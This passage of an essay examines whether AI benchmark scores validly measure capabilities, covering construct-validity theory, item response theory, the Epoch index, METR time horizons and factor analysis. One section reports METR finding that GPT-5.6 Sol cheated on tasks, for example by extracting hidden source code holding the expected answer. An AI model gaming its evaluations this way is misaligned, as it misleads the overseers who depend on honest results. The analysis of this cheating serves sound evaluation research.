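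### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best of the three for research on language models. He objects to the causal account first because he doubts that language models possess reasoning in the sense realists need. He points out that studies of model internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or the addition of numbers. He thinks it would be too strict to reserve capability labels for humans until somebody finds more, because people use the labels to describe and predict what models do, and can do so usefully without settling what exists. He also thinks realists cannot save their account by identifying a capability with behaviour, since a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another.

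He objects that Messick and Kane's account makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethical effects of using a test, that it is hard to say when anyone has established it. Their account also assumes that the tester already has a reasonably clear construct to measure, and testers of "reasoning" in language models don't have one.

In his alternative, researchers write down the network before any test questions, build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts, and resolve any conflicts. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, partly because much evidence supports it and partly because it keeps "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning.

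Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology "can be unambiguously identified" by a network of laws. For example, suppose a network contains only the laws that reasoning correlates with working memory and that neither correlates with emotional intelligence. Swapping the words "reasoning" and "working memory" leaves both laws true. Adding the law that good reasoners continue number sequences distinguishes the two, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning from familiarity with number sequences.

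Freiesleben replies that relations are often enough to characterise a term in practice, and that if psychologists' networks are too thin, it is because getting the same people to sit dozens of tests is hard. Giving language models any number of tests is easy. This seems right but incomplete. A researcher who suspects familiarity can invent a new kind of puzzle in an afternoon and give it to every model that solved the old ones. If the models fail, familiarity becomes the better explanation of their earlier success.

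But running more tests does not add more models, and correlations between benchmarks are calculated across models. With 20 unrelated models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation above 0.44 or below −0.44 about 5% of the time by chance. Real models are often versions of one another or trained on much the same text, so 20 of them may provide only as much evidence as considerably fewer unrelated models. Extra tests also help only if rival explanations predict different results on them. For example, adding benchmarks on which larger models do better would not show whether reasoning or size explains the scores.

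Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when a network is very incomplete, the meaning of its constructs is "underdetermined", and that we will know what anxiety is when we know all the laws about it. One of their examples suggests that even a fairly rich network can leave the meaning unclear. Psychologists built the *Pd* scale of a personality questionnaire from the answers of patients diagnosed as psychopathic. High scores later turned up among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils who later dropped out of school. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed these results, but Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. They took the results as support for a sketchy theory of one underlying trait. A sceptic could say that the label predicts well but that nobody has shown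 it names a single trait.

Starting from the human network also causes trouble. If a model reasons well but has a poor working memory, researchers can keep the human network and blame the tests, or they can change the network. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for validating them are immature. But a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never find out that models differ from people. Changing the network, by Freiesleben's own account, changes the meaning of "reasoning", which will mislead readers who understand the word as they would for a colleague. He accepts that a network for language models may end up different from the human one, but doesn't say how readers would be told.

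Borsboom also says that correlations are not enough "no matter what their size". Freiesleben concedes this but argues that a real cause would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. That is a little too strong, since Cronbach and Meehl mention two tests of the same attribute that hardly correlate because another attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. If there is no cause, Freiesleben thinks a good fit still partly justifies using words from human psychology. That may be enough for predicting what a model will do, but it doesn't explain why the model succeeds.

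Psychologists themselves have made little use of networks. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use them to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes abandoning networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain. Psychologists' neglect of networks doesn't show that the method is wrong, and may be partly due to the cost of testing people. But AI researchers who adopt the method will find fewer worked examples to copy than they might expect from its fame.

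### What benchmark authors report

AI researchers first adopted benchmarks partly to avoid arguments like these. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that DARPA, the American military research agency, spent years funding people who promised to solve translation or object recognition but failed. In the late 1980s it switched to narrow problems with public data and a hidden test set, so that anyone could see whether a program had improved. With language models, researchers returned to broad claims and used benchmark scores to support them.

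Researchers were already criticising this habit by 2021. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach urged computer scientists to treat quantities such as a defendant's risk of reoffending as constructs, and to ask whether the data used to represent them are valid measures. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in the same year that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task, which would rule out a benchmark of general language understanding.

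Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark authors deal with validity in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. Screening with a small language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

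For every benchmark, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the phenomenon the authors wanted to measure, the task they set, the metric they used to score answers, and the claims they made. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one.

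According to the reviewers, 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its phenomenon. This figure is generous because the questionnaire asked whether authors gave their own assessment of validity, and a paper could qualify by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers (35.2%) compared their results with those on similar benchmarks, which is roughly the minimum that a network requires.

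Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model solves 83% of the 500 puzzles and another solves 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the margin of error on the three-point difference is almost five points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Without such an estimate, a paper has not justified even the generalisation step, which nearly all the other steps depend on.

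The reviewers found that 78.2% of papers defined the phenomenon, but judged about half of the definitions to be contested. In 435 of 453 answers, they said that the claims matched the definition's scope. Much of the overgeneralisation may therefore happen later, when someone who hasn't seen the definition reads the word "reasoning" in an announcement.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and they agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether authors had assessed the validity of their benchmark. There seem to have been three possible answers, so guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. The usual correction for chance gives (0.537 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all,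 the corrected figure was only 0.07. This suggests that many definitions are vague, but it also means that the 78.2% figure is not very reliable. The average over all 30 questions was higher, at 0.52.

The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and anything published after 2024, so the benchmarks used in a developer's latest announcement could be better or worse than the ones it covers.

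Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Control for other skills that the task requires, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and vary their wording.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results with the original.
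5. Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items secret.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the phenomenon or for some other reason.
8. Justify each choice that leads from the phenomenon to the final claim.

Most of these eight items are good practice under any theory of validity, and the last is close to Kane's account. None requires showing that the phenomenon exists inside the model and causes the scores. The study of errors comes closest, and Cronbach and Meehl recommended something like it in 1955. They wrote that if a test is supposed to measure mathematical competence, but students' mistakes show that they often misread the question, a low score means something different.

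They also reasoned that a pupil's test score should rise when coaching improves the pupil's schoolwork too, but that the test is a poor measure if coaching raises only the score. A developer who trains a model on thousands of puzzles resembling the benchmark's may likewise improve its work on other tasks or raise only its benchmark score, and we can't tell which from that score.

### Tests that leave too much out or let too much in

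A test underrepresents a construct when it leaves out important parts of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose questions often serve as a benchmark for language models. Competitors may not use calculators, so the people who set the questions choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made only of these questions therefore provides little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers. This omission doesn't matter if the label is "competition mathematics", but "mathematical ability" also covers everyday calculations with awkward numbers, such as those on most invoices.

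The opposite fault is difficulty unrelated to the construct. GSM8K is meant to test reasoning, but its problems also require arithmetic. Suppose a similar problem asks how many pencils a school has left if it buys 17 boxes of 48 and gives away 129. A model that correctly sets up 17 × 48 − 129 but calculates 697 instead of 687 gets no marks, the same score as a model that had no idea what to do. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for this reason, but others who use the benchmark may not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with the expression and having the scoring program calculate the result.

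The slip in the pencil problem is an ordinary wrong answer if the label is "school mathematics", and is irrelevant only if the label is "reasoning". Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, although they think some of the rise in scores over the years comes from models having seen the problems. They object when readers and authors move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" without explaining how the two are related.

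## Turning right answers into a quantity of ability

Even a valid test of reasoning would not show how much better one model reasons than another. If one model solves 50% of the puzzles and its successor solves 73%, the 23-point gap doesn't measure how much reasoning improved, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard puzzles. Psychologists try to address this problem with item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, two of the most quoted numbers in AI, are based on versions of this theory.

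### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises as ability passes difficulty. On a puzzle with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. With *a* = 3 their chances would be 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, so the puzzle would separate them much more clearly.

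Nobody can observe θ, so statisticians estimate it as the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose three puzzles have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1, and a model solves the first two but fails the third.

| Ability tried | Chance of solving first | Chance of solving second | Chance of failing third | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
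| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The estimate is about 1.8, where the last column peaks. Multiplying the chances assumes that, among models of equal ability, those that solve one puzzle are no more likely than the others to solve another.

A model that solved the first and third puzzles would also get 1.8, because when all discriminations are equal only the number of right answers counts. If the third puzzle had a discrimination of 2, the model that solved it would get 2.3 and the one that failed it 1.5, although their averages would still be equal.

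A model that solves all three has no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits its answers better. Estimates also become poor near the top of a test. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that the information an item provides is the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one. An item that a model has a 50% chance of solving is therefore about 13 times as informative as one it has a 98% chance of solving.

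In practice the difficulties are unknown too, so a computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together. Adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. Temperature in Celsius also has an arbitrary zero and unit, and we can still compare rises in it, but ability has a further problem.

### Equal steps that become unequal

Let φ = exp(θ) and β = exp(*b*). The formula then becomes

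P(correct) = φ<sup>*a*</sup> / (φ<sup>*a*</sup> + β<sup>*a*</sup>)

The puzzle with *b* = 1 now has a difficulty of 2.72, and the three models have abilities of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The third model's chance of solving the puzzle is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 0.73 as before. The two formulas give the same probability for every model and every item, so no test result could support one over the other. But the gaps between the models' abilities, which were equal, are now 1.72 and 4.67.

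Suppose a developer's last three models had θ values of 0, 1 and 3, and it announces that the latest model improved twice as much as the one before.

| Scale | Oldest model | Middle model | Latest model | Latest gain compared with previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 times |
| exp(θ) | 1 | 2.72 | 20.09 | 10 times |
| 1 − exp(−θ) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 | half |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, and they predict the same answers if the formula is rewritten to match each scale. So whether one model has "twice as much" ability as another depends on which scale the company picked.

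In August 2026, Gregory Lewis applied this point to AI measurement in general in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis (2026) argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. Higher scores usually do mean a better model, but a score is connected to whatever the test measures, and only through that to the capability people care about. Even if both connections are loose, scores can still rank models correctly, but they can show how much better one model is than another only if both connections are extremely tight.

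Lewis grants that exp(θ) can be a real quantity of something. If all items have the same discrimination, as the Rasch model assumes, doubling exp(θ) doubles an AI model's odds of solving any item. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the Rasch model special status as a measurement model, though it lists the freedom to choose a different curve among the caveats. Lewis objects that exp(θ) measures only how well a model answers questions. If he gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and a friend gets 4, his odds of a right answer are 2.25 times as high, but nobody would conclude that he is 2.25 times as good at maths. Researchers can also drop the assumption that all items share one shape of curve, and then the data support only an ordering.

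Readers of the essay mostly agreed with it. One pointed out that temperature was no easier to measure, since gas and electrical-conductivity thermometers agree only at the points where people force them to. Lewis had already compared AI measurement to early thermometry. Physicists found a better scale by correcting theory and instruments against each other, but they had fixed points such as freezing and boiling water. He sees few of those in AI and thinks economic indicators are the least bad substitute. Another reader replied that, by extrapolation, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years, so even a measure in dollars can give silly forecasts.

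The argument does not affect claims such as "the new model solved 40 more puzzles", which is about puzzles and so is true on any scale of ability. Lewis also accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a scale, as when they judge that the United States and North Korea differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. The claim that one release was a much bigger advance than another might be defensible on those grounds, but the claim that it was twice as big would need further support.

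### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same formula for its index but treats a whole benchmark as one item and replaces the chance of a right answer with a model's average score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. The missing scores don't prevent comparison, because many models were tested on several benchmarks. If older models were tested on X and Y and newer ones on Y and Z, the results on Y allow X and Z to be compared even though no model was tested on both.

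The computer adjusts every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. The paper fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers mean little alone, but they correspond to benchmark scores. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, which Epoch AI lists at 141.96, solved 78% of a set of mock AIME problems and 19% of FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

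Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This linearity depends on the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal gains. The paper also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first gain about 1.5 times the second. The line fitted the data just as well as the curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%.

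Lewis thinks the choice of curve hardly affects the broad trend. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks to separate the latest models. The index's frontier rose by 0.69 units a year after April 2024, about twice the earlier rate of 0.35. Shortly after that date, developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, so part of the acceleration may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. He admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, since the formula may have correctly allowed for the higher discrimination and the acceleration may be real.

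### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its success against human time. In Lewis's notation,

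P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve whenever tasks get twice as long. Its odds are 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

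METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore a rough guide to how difficult a task is for this model. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for two hours.

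Hours have a true zero, so eight hours is twice four hours. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

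Lewis thinks that even the exponential growth of time horizons may have more to do with people than with AI. Each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes roughly doubles its horizon, and he argues that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady progress through harder tasks would then look exponential when measured in hours. He also points out that if capability is proportional to hours, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would have added more capability than the whole previous history of computing.

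Time horizons offer a close parallel to replacing θ with exp(θ). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is a model's capability on the paper's scale. With older models included, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Measured in hours, the later jump was about 30 times the earlier one, according to Lewis, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive.

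In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a different human unit, the share of the world's population that could solve an item. If each level is a factor of ten, an item that 1% of people can solve is at level 2 and one that 0.1% can solve is at level 3. This makes scores on different abilities easier to compare. No one has tested the world's population, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that did take the tests. The levels are also equally spaced only because they chose a logarithmic scale.

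### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most new estimates were within the old margins of error. Lewis reports a stranger effect. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

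The scoring rule mattered even more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
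|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a "robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives METR's earlier trend as one doubling every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

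Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that weren't attempts at the task seems the fairest, but here it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

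METR warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where tasks required judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but Lewis had predicted that extending the scale upwards would be very hard, partly because the people timed on new tasks may be faster or slower than those timed on old ones.

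### The model, the tasks and the rule

Epoch AI refits its index to all the data when new results come in, and warns that this may slightly change the scores of models with no new results. A realist about the index could reply that astronomers also revise their estimates of a star's distance when the star hasn't moved. That is a fair reply if the estimates become more stable as data are added. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some evidence that they do. It refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and the estimated yearly improvement was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. But the benchmarks all came from one collection, which the paper says probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a different collection could give different results.

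That reply is harder to make about Sol's horizon, because the three figures in the table measure different quantities, and more data would not make them converge. A time horizon is a property of a model together with a set of tasks, the people who were timed on them and a scoring rule. That is compatible with the dispositional reading, which already ties a label to stated conditions. If METR tests two models in the same way and gets clearly different horizons, the difference comes from the models. But "Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours" is incomplete without the rule that cheating counts as failure. A company that wants working software would choose that rule, since it can't use a program that passes only because the model found the answers. A security team that wants to know whether Sol can break out of a restricted environment might count the same exploit as a success.

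## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

The Epoch Capabilities Index can give each AI model a single number because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on quite different mental tests and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was responsible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in human scores. The figures for language models are often higher. Such correlations can come from one ability behind all the scores, as a realist might argue, but also from other arrangements.

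### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis treats each test score as a mixture of a few latent variables, called factors, plus a remainder that belongs to that test alone. If there is one factor, and every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula is

*x<sub>j</sub>* = *λ<sub>j</sub>f* + *e<sub>j</sub>*

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is a model's score on test *j*, *f* is its position on the factor and *e<sub>j</sub>* is the remainder. The loading *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of the connection between the test and the factor. If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, *λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>*. The factor accounts for *λ<sub>j</sub>*² of the variance in test *j*.

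*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) fitted one factor to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The highest loading was 0.943, for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Multiplying these loadings gives an expected correlation of 0.72 between the two benchmarks. The factor accounts for 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores, 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores, and an average of 75% across all ten benchmarks.

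Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most. It does not separate out the variance specific to each test, so its percentages are higher. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, a single factor accounts for 50% of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for 60%. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 20%.

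Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. They usually start from eigenvalues, which measure each component's variance in units of one test's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis shuffles each test's scores among the models, which destroys the correlations, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than shuffled data would usually produce. The two rules disagree in one of Krakauer's analyses, which covers nine models and six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis rejects it because 95% of shuffled datasets produced second eigenvalues of up to 1.92.

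Even when researchers agree on the number of factors, the correlations don't settle what the factors are. In this invented example, four tests need two unrelated factors:

| Test | Loading on general ability | Loading on leaning towards mathematics | Loading on mathematics | Loading on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Geometry | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
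| Summaries | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

With two factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. The two columns on the left give 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.80 for algebra and geometry, and 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.48 for algebra and summaries. The two columns on the right give the same correlations. A researcher could therefore report either a general ability plus a leaning towards one kind of test, or two separate abilities, and the scores would fit both descriptions equally well. Statisticians call switching between these descriptions a rotation, and they usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

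### One factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They used the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against its simplicity, to choose the number of factors, and found three. They named these factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively.

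The solution fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample. The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, since 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, Cohere and OpenAI. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, also produced three factors with much the same tasks in each.

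Calling the factor "reasoning" was a judgement. Its two highest loadings were for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Reasoning questions from an American law school admission test had less than half the loading of either. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason to avoid a misleading answer it has stored. That may be right, and mathematics problems also loaded highly, but a reader who sees only the name would probably not guess that TruthfulQA and BBQ loaded highest.

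Their best evidence against a single ability comes from instruction tuning, extra training that teaches models to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). If both factors were one ability, the two correlations should have had the same sign.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied a much larger sample, starting with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results, and removing redundant ones to leave 591. Scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73. As Kearns recounts, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the tests into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They ended up with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance,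 and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. This is a problem for Freiesleben's proposal to start from the human theory, although twelve tests may be too few to separate that many abilities.

Kearns reports that the general factor was named "Artificial General Ability", while Krakauer reports the name as "Artificial General Achievement". As with the SAT, the correlations are the same under either name.

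Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variance. They then used two language models to help name each factor from the tasks that loaded most strongly on it. The evidence for some of the names is weak. For example, the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" was 0.38, so the factor accounts for only about 14% of the variance even in the task most closely related to it.

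When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, they recovered nearly the same eight factors. But their method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so it could not have found eight related abilities with a general one above them. They also chose a rotation that ties each task to as few factors as possible, which tends to divide a general factor among the others, as in the right-hand columns of the table above. They say they are not claiming that eight is the uniquely correct number.

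Using more factors did not improve forecasts either. Maimon and colleagues compared the scores of 13 of the models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The average of a model's eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with its rating, while a plain average of its task scores correlated at about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a few tasks that closely resemble what people ask on the website.

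Finding eight factors therefore does not contradict the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found by parallel analysis. The two studies used different models, tasks and rules. A general factor also covers only the tests used to derive it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models picture puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of human reasoning in which people complete a pattern. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be much higher, but the result is a reason not to assume that scores on a new test will rise with the general factor.

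### What fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the possible scores missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. All the correlations he could calculate between benchmarks in a larger set were also positive. At one point he writes that six benchmarks have 28 positive correlations between them, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs, and the 28 belong to a different set of eight.

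The "fall" in his title does not mean that models became less capable. It refers to the first component's share of the variance:

| Models released | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been taking the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. Some concentrated on code, for example, and others on reasoning models.

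This may have happened, but the samples are too small to show it. If five benchmarks are equally correlated with one another, a share of 92% corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 between each pair, and a share of 77% to a correlation of 0.71. With seven unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. Krakauer concedes that nobody can test the 64% figure, because it comes from four models on four benchmarks.

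Rising scores could also have caused some of the fall in correlations. When most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small, and luck and faulty questions account for more of those differences. The benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks then drop even if no developer has specialised.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks' scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that models trade off one kind of task against another, but the subtraction creates negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks had almost equal loadings, so each model's remainders add up to nearly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative remainders on others. With exactly equal loadings and equally variable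 remainders, the average correlation would be −0.25 whether or not any model had made a trade-off.

### How many causes can look like one

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Tests correlate because their selections overlap.

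In a language model, the elements might be facts, word meanings and small habits of calculation. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, each model has a 50% chance of having learned each one, and a model's score on a test is the number of the test's elements it has learned. Test A draws on 49% of the elements, test B on 64% and test C on 81%. If B's elements are selected at random, they will include about 64% of A's 4,900 elements, or 3,136. The correlation between scores on two tests is the number of elements the tests share divided by the square root of the product of the number of elements in each test.

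| Tests | Elements in each | Elements in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4,900 and 6,400 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| A and C | 4,900 and 8,100 | 3,969 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 6,400 and 8,100 | 5,184 | 0.72 |

One factor with loadings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 reproduces these correlations exactly, since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An exact fit is unsurprising with only three tests, because one factor has three adjustable loadings and can match most sets of three positive correlations. But each loading is the square root of the share of elements that the test draws on, and this holds however many tests we add. A fourth test that drew on 36% of the elements would have a loading of 0.6 and correlate at 0.42, 0.48 and 0.54 with the other three.

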